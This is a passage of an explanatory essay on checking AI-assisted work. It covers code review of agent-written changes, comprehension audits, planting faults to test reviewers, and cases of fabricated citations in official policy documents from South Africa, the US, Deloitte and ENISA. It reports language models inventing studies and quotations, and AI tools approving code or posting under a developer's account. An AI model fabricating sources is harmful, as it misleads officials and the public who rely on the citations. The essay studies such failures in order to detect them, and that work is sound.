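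People on the other side make several arguments. Huxiu quotes the engineer Cindy Sridharan, who says that people who can't debug their code have no claim to own it, and that customers shouldn't trust such a supplier. Christine Lemmer-Webber, an open-source developer, warns that people can begin with careful reviews and gradually relax them without ever deciding to stop. In *Should we still design code for humans?* (2026), from the consultancy Thoughtworks, a programmer argues that people have to keep working with the code itself to keep its design sound, and admits to having a stake in that conclusion.

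In practice, probably few people read every line. Codeminer42's *Stop Reading AI Code. Start Measuring It.* was written by someone who first dismissed Martin's view, then admitted to skimming AI-written code like everyone else. Someone who skims and believes they have read the code may be worse off than someone who knows they haven't and writes more tests.

In *Releasing AI-generated software* (2026), the programmer and author Mark Seemann examines what either practice can justify. He points out that reading code never guaranteed it was correct, since careful reviewers have always missed faults, though his first reaction was to ask how anyone could know that unread code was correct. He sees software engineering as making predictions about a program that a test could prove wrong, and testing them quickly. For example, anyone can test the prediction that a customer who requests another customer's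 invoice gets an error, without opening the code.

Seemann also identifies the main weakness of this approach, the test that nobody thinks to write. He concludes that nothing in principle rules out a process run entirely by language models, though he doesn't claim that one exists yet, and that it should be judged against people, not perfection. Even a process that released fewer faults than people do would still release some, and he expects courts to look for a person who signed off.

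This seems right, but a team that could in principle do without reading the code would still need to know whether its current tests are good enough. Both Hashimoto and Martin could also miss the invoice fault. Hashimoto would catch it only if he wondered who owned the invoice while he read, and Martin only if one of his acceptance tests involved two customers. Someone reading the code can become suspicious of something that nobody thought to test. Tests are still useful because they run again after every later change, even if no one remembers to check for the fault.

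### What evidence would settle the dispute?

Records of past reviews give conflicting evidence on how much human review agent-written code gets. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written requests. He and colleagues found the opposite trend inside the company they studied. Agarwal and colleagues also found that agent-written requests got either more or less independent review than human-written ones, depending on whether the developer who started the agent counted as an independent reviewer. None of these figures measure how many faults the reviews caught.

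A better test would randomly assign similar changes to two groups. In the first group, people would read every line of code. In the second, they would spend the same number of hours writing requirements and improving tests, without reading the code. Researchers would then count the serious faults that reached users over the following year, weight them by the harm they caused, and record how long each took to repair. Repair time matters because Sridharan's objection is about what happens after something breaks.

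Such a trial would need to be large because serious faults are rare. If they got through in 2% of changes under one method and 1% under the other, researchers would need about 2,300 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Ten developers who each open 44 pull requests a month would produce the total of 4,600 in ten to eleven months, so a medium-sized company could run the trial. Planting known faults and removing them before release would produce results sooner, but only for the kinds of fault the researchers thought to plant.

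How many faults automated checks miss may well depend on the type of change. People reading the code might find many more faults than the checks do in code that handles logins, but hardly any more in code that formats a report. Osmani would require both a person to think through possible attacks and a security tool to scan the code whenever a change touches logins, payments, passwords or input from strangers.

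## How can a team show that someone checked and understood the work?

A team can require a person to think through possible attacks before a payment page goes live, as Osmani recommends, but afterwards the only record is usually an approval. If a customer asks months later who checked the invoice button, Marta's team can produce Joost's name, a date and a time, which prove only that someone using his account clicked "approve".

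### What an approval record proves

An approval may not apply to the code that went live. Farrag and Saber describe GitHub's automatic merging, which accepts a pull request as soon as the required reviews and checks are in place. If Joost approves a pull request on Monday and Marta's agent adds to it on Tuesday, the new version can merge with only Monday's approval. GitHub has a setting that cancels approvals when the code changes, but Farrag and Saber infer that it is off by default.

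A written comment is better evidence than a silent approval, but AI may have written it. Claude Code can post replies in a review discussion under the developer's account, and only a label in the text shows that the developer didn't write them.

Farrag and Saber wanted to know whether any record could show that someone had done the checking. In August 2026 they collected 121 documents, including the manuals of four coding tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and 18 policy documents from seven providers. For each of the nine events from task assignment to deployment, they noted five things:

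- authority, or who may act
- execution, or who acted and under which identity
- verification, or who has to check and whether the software enforces it
- consequence, or who is responsible for the output under the provider's terms
- record, or what evidence remains

Several providers' terms require users to check the output, but Farrag and Saber found no page describing a record of that check for any tool or event. GitHub's audit log, for example, lists each submitted review but has no field for whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented on it. The log deletes each entry after 180 days.

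They conclude that seven months after a merge, nobody could tell from these records who endorsed the change. That seems too strong, because in September 2026 Bodkin and colleagues could still retrieve reviews from early 2024 through GitHub's API. The reviews remain available longer than the log, but they don't show what the reviewer examined.

The record of an approval looks the same whether a person or software judged the change. Cursor is the clearest example. Its terms make the user responsible for evaluating the code it suggests, but it also sells a feature that evaluates pull requests and approves those below a risk level the user sets. The user probably remains responsible after delegating the review, so the terms and the product don't strictly contradict each other. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced a similar option for its own AI reviewer, switched off by default.

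Farrag and Saber's own checks give reason for caution about their main finding, that the documentation lacks such a record. They had made eight other claims that something was missing, and readers who hadn't made those claims refuted five of them by finding the passage said to be missing. Other readers confirmed the main finding, but not through the formal procedure used for the eight, so such a record may still turn up. The study covers what vendors document, but a team can keep better records of its own.

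Reading leaves no trace, and a compulsory form mostly proves that someone filled it in, so some people doubt that better records are possible. A team can partly solve this by recording checks that other people can repeat. Joost could write that he logged in as one customer, requested another customer's invoice and got an error. An agent could write the same sentence, but anyone who repeated the test would find out whether it was true.

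### Why a signed build record doesn't help much

Cryptographic signatures offer stronger proof, but they prove where a program came from, not that someone checked or understood it. When a build system turns source code into a finished program, it can compute a fingerprint, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and sign it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the program is the one the build system produced.

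Three well-known projects build on this idea. In-toto links signed records of several steps, each listing the step's input and output files. SLSA sets levels of protection for build records. Sigstore ties a signature to an identity, such as an email account, and records the signature in a public log. According to Farrag and Saber, all three can show that a step ran and who ran it, but not that a person reviewed the change.

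For the invoice button, such records could prove that the program on the server came from the exact code Joost approved. This would rule out an attacker having swapped the files. But the signatures would be just as valid on the version that leaks invoices. Joost could also sign a statement that he had reviewed the code, but his signature would prove only that he, or someone with his key, had made the statement.

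### Do people understand the code that AI writes for them?

Since records can't show understanding, a team has to test for it. Two experiments suggest that it shouldn't take the answer for granted.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which saw their code and could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

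The group with AI scored 17% lower. This probably means 17 percentage points, because The Decoder describes a chart with averages of around 50% and 65%. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. People with AI took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, which is not a significant difference.

Scores seem to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In the three that involved more thinking, such as asking only about concepts, average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, which included leaving all the code to the assistant, they ranged from 24% to 39%. The best scores came from people who had the assistant write the code and then worked on understanding it. But the six groups contained only 26 people in total, and people chose how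 to use the assistant, so the high scorers may have been more curious to begin with.

InfoQ (2026) calls the participants mostly junior, although more than half had been programming for at least seven years. General coding experience evidently didn't make up for the lost practice with this library.

While that experiment tested how well people learn a new tool, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understand a program they have just made. Fifty-four computer science students built a small browser game, a variation on tic-tac-toe. Half got an agent that edited their files directly. The others got a chatbot that offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code while seeing only short extracts of it, and spent up to 20 minutes adding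 features without the agent.

The students who used the agent finished sooner than those who used the chatbot, and their games met more of the requirements, but they understood their code much less well. Their scores for understanding were more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user would score higher than nearly four in five agent users. The two groups did about equally well in the final task, apparently because the agent users started with better code but knew less about it.

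Agent users did worse on three of the four types of question that Balepur and colleagues asked. They were worse at recognising what their code contained and at explaining what a part of it was for, but not clearly worse at predicting how the game would behave if someone changed a piece of code. Prediction is arguably the skill Joost needs most, since a reviewer has the code open and doesn't have to remember it. So the experiment shows that people know an agent's code less well than their own, but it is weaker evidence that they would judge a change to it badly.

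Students who reviewed the agent's edits more carefully tended to understand the work better. The seven who accepted edits file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who accepted them automatically. These groups were small, though, and the file-by-file group had also scored higher on a quiz beforehand. Even that group scored lower than the average chatbot user.

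With the agent, beginners also produced games as accurate as those of experienced students, but they still understood them less. A team lead who sees only the finished work can't tell from its quality whether the person who submitted it could explain it.

### Asking people to explain their work

In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors question people about their own work. Bodkin and colleagues designed these audits for companies that develop the most advanced AI, where AI already writes most of the code.

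The auditors choose a piece of work, which might be one experiment or hundreds of pull requests with a common purpose. They question the people who directed it and accepted the results, no matter how much of it AI did. For each important aspect, at least one of these people must be able to answer, but nobody has to know everything. The people being questioned may use software to navigate the code, but not to produce answers. A meeting might last up to 90 minutes.

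The required depth depends on the subject:

| Required understanding | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep | The design, how the code behaves and how the team made its decisions |
| Familiar | The main findings and the analysis behind them |
| Limited | Why the AI model itself behaves as it does, which the field as a whole doesn't fully understand |

An invented example in the paper shows why auditors need follow-up questions. A team has built a system that runs many experiments and automatically passes on the best result. Its tests pass, and people have reviewed every pull request. The team lead explains the design well and says that the system leaves out runs that stop early. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague opens the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether that has ever happened,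 and the team fails the audit.

After a failure, work on the audited piece stops. The company also can't release or internally use any system that depends on it until the team shows that it has closed the gap. If the gap is less critical, the team passes on condition that it closes the gap by a deadline. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its permission to release and must withdraw affected releases. The audits must not lead to disciplinary action or worse performance reviews for individuals.

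A pass doesn't mean that the work is good. In a second invented example, an engineer passes despite a flawed analysis because he can explain what he did and admits what he can't justify. By the same logic, Marta would show that she understands her button if she explained that it lets any logged-in customer open any invoice, though someone in the room should object to that security flaw.

Auditors can't question everyone, so they need to know how many audits are enough. If a share *f* of all work would fail and they pick *n* pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

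1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, auditing 17 pieces at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one piece in twenty would fail, that chance falls to 58%, and it takes 45 audits to reach 90%. Auditors looking for rarer failures therefore have to pick the work where they suspect them.

### Review data from 224 organisations

A fall in human review may be a warning sign. Bodkin and colleagues measured human review in 2,135 public repositories (shared codebases) from 224 organisations that work on AI, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. They set aside 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. In June 2026, people reviewed 20% of the merged pull requests from those accounts.

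Among the remaining requests, people reviewed a smaller share of those with traces of AI, and the median monthly gap was 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappears when the researchers weight each repository by its number of regular contributors. The figures for June 2026 show the difference:

| Merged pull requests that a person reviewed | No AI detected | AI detected |
|---|---|---|
| Every pull request counts equally | 78.8% | 71.2% |
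| Repositories weighted by contributors | 78.2% | 78.1% |

In the first row, a repository where three people merge 1,000 AI-written changes counts for far more than one where 30 people merge 100. The second row reverses that weighting, so the gap seems to come from repositories that merge many AI-written changes per person. The first row is more relevant to users, who depend on the code whichever project it comes from. The second better reflects the habits of the average contributor, and shows no sign that AI use makes people skip reviews. Much AI-written code carries no trace of AI and ends up in the "no AI" column, which also blurs the comparison.

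Reviewers also comment less than they used to. In early 2024 they wrote about four comments per 1,000 changed lines. By June 2026 they wrote 1.8 where the researchers detected no AI and 1.4 where they did. More than half of this fall is due to larger changes. The published totals imply that comments per reviewed pull request fell less, from about 1.4 to 1.1 over the same period, with or without detected AI.

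### Cost, coaching and the lack of a trial

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit. A leading AI company can manage that, but it is too much time for a feature as small as a download button. Bodkin and colleagues leave ordinary software for later research.

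A small team could try a much simpler check. Once a week, the team lead could pick a merged change at random and question its author and approver for half an hour, without warning. This takes one and a half working hours in total across the three people. The check lacks the auditors' independence, since the lead may want the release as much as anyone, and nobody knows yet how well it would work. A ministry could do the same with Ruth's paper by asking how the study on school streets counted injuries.

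People could also prepare for the questions. To prevent this, auditors choose the work and prepare in secret, give short notice, and ask follow-up questions that a rehearsed answer won't cover. It is harder to tell whether people understood the work when they approved it. Someone who studied the code last night may do better than a colleague who understood it in March and has since forgotten the details. Auditors are supposed to look for notes made at the time of approval, but an AI can write those too.

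No company has tried the audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature. In the pilot, two auditors would grade separately and would have to agree at least 90% of the time. If every team passed, the staff might understand their work, or the questions might be too easy. Auditing a few people who had never worked on the code and had only an hour to read it could help show which. If they passed too, the questions would be too easy.

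### Planting faults to test the reviewers

A team can test its reviewers by giving them changes with faults it already knows about, much as the operator Ferris and Bonilla interviewed did with her automated tests.

To test human reviewers, a colleague takes a correct change, removes something important such as the ownership check, and puts the faulty version in the normal review queue. The software must block the merge even if the reviewer approves it. The fault should get past the automated tests, because otherwise it never reaches a reviewer.

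If reviewers find 14 of 20 planted faults, their detection rate is 70%. But 20 is a small sample, so the true rate could be quite different. A common way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the share found, *n* is the number of faults and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 20, this gives a range from 48% to 85%, so the reviewers may be missing anywhere from one in seven faults to half of them. If they catch 56 out of 80, the rate is still 70%, but the range narrows to 59% to 79%.

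The rate can also help a team estimate how many real faults it has missed. If the same reviewers found 21 real faults over the same period, and that was 70% of the total, there were 30 faults and they missed 9. At the ends of the range, they would have missed about 4 or about 23. This assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. They may well be easier, since a colleague had to think of them, and in that case the team has missed more than it calculates.

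Reviewers also behave differently when they know that faults have been planted. If a careful reviewer normally finds one fault about every 17 hours, doubling the number of faults by planting more shortens that to about every eight hours. Finding faults more often may keep reviewers alert, which is a benefit in itself, but the measured rate is then weak evidence of how they would review without planted faults.

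### What planted faults do to trust

Planting faults means deceiving colleagues, and people can resent that even when the purpose is good. In 2021 the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, stopped accepting contributions from the University of Minnesota. Researchers there had submitted deliberately flawed changes, without asking first, to see whether the maintainers would notice. The maintainers had lost time to the experiment and could no longer assume that the university's other contributions were made in good faith.

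A team can avoid the worst of this by agreeing to the tests beforehand, so that everyone knows faults will be planted but not when. It also has to decide whose name goes on a planted change. If the team uses Marta's, Joost may start to wonder whether her honest mistakes were planted, and she could later pass off a real fault as a test. An invented author would avoid those problems, but reviewers would soon learn to look harder at unfamiliar names. It is probably better to use Marta's name with her consent and tell Joost as soon as he has decided whether to approve the change. Someone other than Marta should keep the list of planted faults, so that nobody can add to it afterwards.

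If Joost finds 14 out of 20 and a colleague finds 17, managers can't conclude that the colleague is the better reviewer. The colleague's range is 64% to 95%, which overlaps so much with Joost's that the difference could easily be luck. Scores that count towards a bonus would encourage reviewers to object to everything, so the team should also record how often they reject sound changes.

Looking at which faults people missed is more useful. If five of the six missed faults were about who may see which data, the team could start writing access rules into its task descriptions, which would have helped Joost more than a score.

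## How did fabricated sources get into published policy documents?

In 2025 and 2026, governments published several official documents that cited studies that don't exist. These errors accidentally tested the governments' review processes, much as a software team might plant faults to test its reviewers. In each of the cases below, outsiders exposed the false references.

### Two papers that South Africa's Cabinet approved

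South Africa's communications department drafted a national AI policy, the Cabinet approved it for public comment, and the government published it on 10 April 2026. Article One, a civil rights group, pointed out in a letter that six of the draft's 67 references were fictitious. According to *Two Senior South African Officials Identified in AI Hallucination Probe*, the letter prompted an investigation by the news outlet News24, which published its findings two weeks after the draft came out.

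The minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the draft's withdrawal two days later. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes him as saying that unverified AI-generated citations were the most plausible explanation. He promised "consequence management" for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

So far, that seems to have meant two suspensions. *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the department suspended two unnamed officials as a precaution while it investigated, which is not a finding that they did anything wrong. The investigation was still open in mid-June, when ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reported the draft's formal withdrawal, which took effect on 12 June, two days after the deadline for public comments. Nobody seems to have published the investigation's outcome since.

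In September Malatsi promised a new draft by March. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) quotes him as saying that his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft onwards. If so, the minister's office took a close interest in the drafts but still missed the fabricated references. People can argue hard about what a policy should do without opening any of its sources. The Cabinet, including ministers from the African National Congress, also missed the fabrications. The party's spokesperson later called the failure "catastrophic" and demanded the names of those responsible.

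News24 found more than 100 fabricated references in a Department of Home Affairs white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees, which the Cabinet had also approved. TechCentral's *Two more officials suspended over AI policy debacle* (2026) reports that Home Affairs also suspended two officials.

Home Affairs argued that the references did not affect the policy itself, because they appeared only in a list at the end and the text never cited them. That may be true, but it means the list did not support anything in the policy. The list still misled readers who took its length as a sign of thorough research.

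### The American grant rules and what the judge said about them

On 23 June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. It required applicants to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which it defined as understanding how a healthy body functions. The grant notices cited seven articles.

Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued. Kate Talmor, one of the lawyers behind Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), looked up the articles and told the court in July that five of the seven could not be found as cited. Two seemed to be invented, and the other three were not in the journals named, though their titles resembled those of articles in different journals.

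In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper blocked the new requirements while the case continues. He wrote that the notices cited studies that appeared either not to exist or not to support the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that anyone at HHS had used AI. The counts come from Talmor, but HealthDay (2026) attributes them to the judge and puts the missing studies at the centre of the ruling.

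In fact they played a small part in it. The remark takes up one sentence and a quotation from Talmor on page 46 of a 61-page opinion. US agencies must act reasonably and explain their decisions, and Cooper gave three reasons why HHS had probably failed to do so:

- Some of its requirements were too vague to follow.
- Several ran counter to the evidence, ignored an important part of the problem or relied on aims that Congress had not intended.
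- HHS had not acknowledged how much it was changing the programme.

HHS would probably still have lost with seven genuine references. The citations concern only one requirement under the second reason, and Cooper had other grounds even there. The law requires three quarters of the grant money to go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has already proved effective. HHS had noted a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy, and the plaintiffs said no suitable programme existed.

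The ruling is provisional, and the government's lawyers said the emergency timetable left no time to discuss the merits fully. It also came after people had acted on the notices. By the time applications closed on 23 July, King County had designed a new abstinence programme to fit the notices. Cooper did not restore the grants HHS had already ended, which were worth about $67 million, according to Common Dreams.

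### Earlier cases in 2025

In May 2025, a commission led by the HHS secretary released the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. Within about a week, the news outlet NOTUS found that at least seven of the report's cited sources didn't exist, according to BioSpace's *Fake Citations Plague RFK Jr.’s MAHA Report*. The New York Times' *White House Health Report Included Fake Citations* (2025) reports that the fictitious studies covered drug advertising, mental illness and asthma medication for children.

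The White House press secretary spoke of "formatting issues", and the government published a revised version within hours. A formatting error can misprint the details of a real study, but it can't explain references to studies that don't exist.

The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's employment department that contained fabricated academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The report had passed Deloitte's own quality assurance, according to TechCentral's *The AI policy that AI broke* (2026). Academics raised concerns about it through the *Australian Financial Review* in August 2025. Deloitte published a corrected version and refunded part of its fee.

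Deloitte's fee was 440,000 Australian dollars, then worth about 290,000 US dollars. Some accounts say it refunded $290,000 out of $440,000, but they seem to have mixed up the currencies. Both figures probably describe the whole fee, so neither shows how much Deloitte paid back.

In November 2025 *The Independent*, a Canadian news outlet, reported fake citations in a 526-page health care report that Deloitte had written for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Deloitte corrected and reissued that report too.

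The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, admitted that two of its 2025 threat reports contained sources invented by AI. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, had checked one of the reports and found that 26 of its 492 footnotes were incorrect, as *Der Spiegel* reported.

### How certain is it that AI was responsible?

A reference that leads nowhere doesn't prove that a language model wrote it. Web pages disappear, and people were copying faulty references from one another long before chatbots. HealthDay, citing the *Washington Post*, mentions at least 21 dead links among the 522 footnotes of the children's health report, but some of those may once have led to real pages. The evidence for AI use varies a good deal:

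| Document | References found faulty | Evidence that AI was involved | Who found the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, AI policy | At least 6 of 67 (9%) | The minister thought it most plausible, and the department's head later blamed AI tools | A civil rights group, then journalists |
| South Africa, white paper | More than 100 | The department referred to "apparent" AI hallucinations | Journalists |
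| US grant notices | 5 of 7 (71%) | The pattern of errors only | A lawyer for the other side |
| US children's health report | At least 7 of 522 (1%) | Traces of ChatGPT in some web addresses | Journalists |
| Deloitte, Australia | No agreed count | Deloitte admitted it | Academics, then journalists |
| ENISA, one of two reports | 26 of 492 (5%) | ENISA admitted it | University researchers |

Deloitte made the most specific admission, telling Australia's finance department in an email that generative AI had caused errors in footnotes and the reference list. There is also strong evidence in the children's health report, where the *Washington Post* found some web addresses with the marker "oaicite", which many people regard as a sign that text came from ChatGPT. Some of the report's references therefore probably came from ChatGPT, but the marker doesn't show who wrote the rest of it.

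The evidence that HHS used AI to write the grant notices is weaker. A careless person could have slightly changed three real titles and listed them under the wrong journals. It is harder to see how someone working without AI would cite two articles that don't exist, unless they made them up on purpose.

The percentages can't be used to rank the documents, because the people who checked them were looking for different things. Talmor looked up every article cited in the grant notices. The figures for the AI policy and the children's health report are minimums. ENISA's 26 footnotes were described as "incorrect", which covers more than invented sources.

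Whether AI was involved makes little difference to who must answer for the document, since an official who submits a reference without opening it is responsible either way. It matters more to an institution that wants to prevent a repeat, because banning chatbots won't help if the problem is that nobody opens the sources.

### Why clearance didn't catch them

Lack of time doesn't explain the fabricated sources well, although reviewers of AI-written code often have far more to read than they have time for. At three minutes per reference, someone could have looked up all seven articles in the grant notices in about 20 minutes, and the 67 references in South Africa's AI policy in less than three and a half hours. The children's health report, with 522 footnotes, and the ENISA report, with 492, would have taken about three working days each (25 to 26 hours).

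A more likely explanation is that nobody was assigned to check the sources. No one has publicly identified a person in any of these cases whose job was to open each source. TechCentral remarks that South Africa's department proposed seven new institutions to govern AI while it had no apparent controls on its own use of the technology. Some kind of check existed, since Malatsi mentioned people responsible for quality assurance and Deloitte had a quality assurance process. But a quality check can cover structure, tone, legal risk and house style without covering the references.

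The senior people who approved these documents had other things to decide. A cabinet minister wants to know what a policy will cost and who will object, and can reasonably expect the department to have looked up its own sources. But each approval makes the next person less inclined to check, so Ruth's invented article on school streets could get past both her director and the minister's office. Deloitte's Australian client probably had even less reason to suspect anything, since it was paying a large firm for its expertise.

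A quick spot check could easily have missed the problem. If somebody had looked up two of the 67 South African references at random, the chance of hitting one of the six known fakes was

1 − (61/67 × 60/66) ≈ 17%

so five times out of six, the person would have come away reassured.

Outsiders could catch a false reference that insiders missed without reading more carefully, because there are many more of them and only one has to find it. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance of looking up a fabricated source. The chance that at least one person finds it would then be about 10% for ten people in a clearance chain (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and over 99% for 500 outside readers. The 1% is invented, but the difference remains large for any small number.

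Some outsiders are also better able than officials to spot a fake reference, or have more reason to look for one. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, could tell at once whether a paper listed under her name was hers. Journalists can publish a story about a fake reference, and Talmor's clients stood to win their case. A ministry official who finds one faces a delayed publication and an awkward conversation with a colleague.

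### Errors that are harder to see

A missing article is the easiest kind of error to prove. The grant notices and Deloitte's report also contained, or were accused of containing, several others:

| Error | What it takes to find it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | Looking it up | Two of the articles in the grant notices |
| The details are wrong | Looking it up and comparing title and journal | Three more articles in the same notices |
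| The quotation is invented | Opening the source and searching for the words | The court judgment in Deloitte's report |
| The source doesn't support the claim | Reading the source | Cooper's other complaint about the studies on body literacy |
| Contrary evidence is missing | Knowing the field | Research, according to the plaintiffs, against the idea that birth control risks later infertility |
| Options are missing | Knowing what else the drafter could have proposed | Other approaches that HHS had previously funded |
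| A rule is too vague | Trying to apply it | The ban on "normalising" sexual activity among minors |

Anyone with an internet connection can check the first two rows, and software can help. Checking the later rows takes more time and knowledge, and the results are more open to dispute. HHS could hardly defend citing a nonexistent article, but it could defend its choice of approach as a policy decision.

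The harder errors, vague rules and the omission of inconvenient research, did more to decide the grants case than the seven articles did, and Cooper spent much more of his opinion on them. Hennepin County, for example, could not tell from the rules whether its staff could discuss sex at all in a programme to prevent pregnancy. Nothing suggests that AI caused these errors, and officials have always been able to make them without it, sometimes deliberately.

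Still, a language model can easily produce the same faults. If Ruth asks for a paper that argues for closing streets outside schools, she will probably get one. It may cite only real studies and describe each correctly, yet never mention that a lower speed limit might prevent as many injuries at less cost, and checking the references would not reveal that omission.

Correcting the references can make such a problem harder to notice. If the study behind a claim doesn't exist, the claim is unsupported, and the drafter should ask whether it is still true. Revising the children's health report took a few hours, which is enough time to replace some footnotes but not to reconsider the arguments that relied on them. Once a real study replaces the invented one, readers can't tell that the drafter made the claim first and found the evidence afterwards.

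### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Almost all known cases involve invented sources because those are easier to find than misdescriptions of real ones. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that 100 policy papers contain an invented source and 500 misdescribe a real one. If outsiders expose 30% of the first group and 2% of the second, the public learns of 30 papers with invented sources and 10 with misdescribed ones. Invented sources would then seem three times as common as misdescriptions, when they are actually one-fifth as common.

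The cases are also unusual because most of the documents were prominent or politically contested, which gave journalists or opponents a reason to check the footnotes. AI-invented sources are more newsworthy in an AI policy than in a parking strategy. An unpublished ministry briefing may influence a decision just as much, but no outsider will check its references.

An unsupported claim can also go unnoticed because it has no reference at all. If Ruth had written that closures elsewhere cut injuries by a third and left out the footnote, the claim would have been just as unsupported, but the web editor would have had no missing link to worry about. An institution that responded to these scandals by publishing fewer sources would have fewer scandals without improving its evidence.

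The known cases also can't show how often AI-assisted drafting goes wrong, because nobody has counted the papers that officials drafted with AI and checked properly. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to pick published policy papers at random, find out which were drafted with AI, and read the sources behind their main claims. They would also need to include papers written without AI, since some of those will cite studies their authors never opened.

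## How can officials draft policy with AI and still catch errors?

A safer workflow makes it someone's job to open every source, and it starts before the model has written anything.

### Six steps for Ruth's paper

Suppose Ruth's ministry asks her to redo her paper on closing streets outside schools. She and the ministry's librarian first choose perhaps 20 studies and reports, including some unfavourable to closures, and save a copy of each. Ruth then gives them to the model and asks for a draft based only on them.

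Next, Ruth makes a table with a row for every factual claim in the draft, giving the source, the page and the exact passage. She would have no source to enter for the claim that closures cut injuries by a third. She has to find the passages herself, or at least search each document for the words the model gives her, because a model can invent quotations too.

A colleague who didn't write the draft then opens every source and compares each passage with the claim it is cited for. Ruth records which tool she used, which parts she used it for and what she gave it. Finally, the head of unit names one person to clear the facts, one to clear the law and one to judge whether the recommendation follows and whether the paper considers the right options.

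| Step | Errors it can catch | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the sources first | Claims that no research supports | A one-sided selection |
| Draft only from those sources | Most invented references | Misreadings, and facts the model adds from elsewhere |
| Tie each claim to a passage | Unsupported claims and invented quotations | Passages taken out of context |
| Have a second person open every source | Misreadings and missing context | Weak studies and missing options |
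| Record AI use | None directly, but it shows where to look after an error turns up | Everything the checks missed |
| Name who clears facts, law and judgement | Gaps that each person thought someone else had covered | Mistakes the named person lacks the time or knowledge to see |

Nobody seems to have tested this sequence as a whole. Each step responds to a known kind of failure, but a ministry that adopted the sequence would still have to find out how many errors got through.

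The second person has to check the final text. In 2025, journalists found AI-generated errors in an education plan that two researchers had written for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* reports that the researchers said the errors probably entered the text within government, after they had submitted their draft. A ministry can reopen the row in Ruth's table whenever someone edits a claim or a reference, just as a software team can cancel an approval when the code changes.

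### How many references should someone open?

Opening every source is slow, so a busy office will be tempted to check a sample. South Africa's draft AI policy had at least six false references among 67. If somebody checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false one is

1 − C(61, n) / C(67, n)

where C(61, n) is the number of ways to pick *n* references from the 61 others, and C(67, n) the number of ways to pick *n* from all 67.

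| References checked | Chance of finding at least one of six | Chance of finding it if only one is false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 15% |
| 20 | 89% | 30% |
| 30 | 98% | 45% |
| 67 | 100% | 100% |

A sample of 20 references would therefore probably have included at least one of the six false ones in the South African draft, which would have been enough to send it back. But it would have included only 1.8 of them on average, leaving about four in the paper. If a sample turns up even one invented source, the reviewer should return the draft and the drafter should have to check the rest.

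Confirming that all 67 sources exist takes a few hours. Reading enough of each to see whether it supports the claim might take 15 minutes per source, or about 17 hours in total. If the drafter has already recorded the page and passage in a claims table, five minutes per source may be enough, or less than six hours in total. The table therefore saves the checker about 11 hours, though Ruth has to spend some of that time making it.

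### Can software check the citations?

Software can easily check whether a cited article is in a library database, so a person can start by looking up the references it doesn't find. Those sources may still be real, since many reports that officials cite aren't in such databases.

Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University published SourceCheckup, a tool that uses a language model to judge whether a cited web page supports a medical statement. Its judgments agreed with the consensus of a group of doctors 88% of the time. The researchers also used it to assess other models, and found that around 30% of the individual statements GPT-4o made with web search had no support in the sources it cited. The rate is probably lower for current models, since GPT-4o is now old, and results from medical web pages may not apply to policy research.

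Suppose a policy paper has 67 references, six of them bad, and a tool is right 88% of the time about both good and bad references. It would flag about five of the bad ones and seven of the good ones. A person would then have to open 12 or 13 sources instead of 67, which would take about three hours at 15 minutes each. But if the tool's mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags all six bad references is only 0.88⁶, or 46%. The tool would help a ministry that otherwise checks nothing, but its results don't justify leaving the sources that support the main recommendation unopened.

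### Does the time saved cover the checking?

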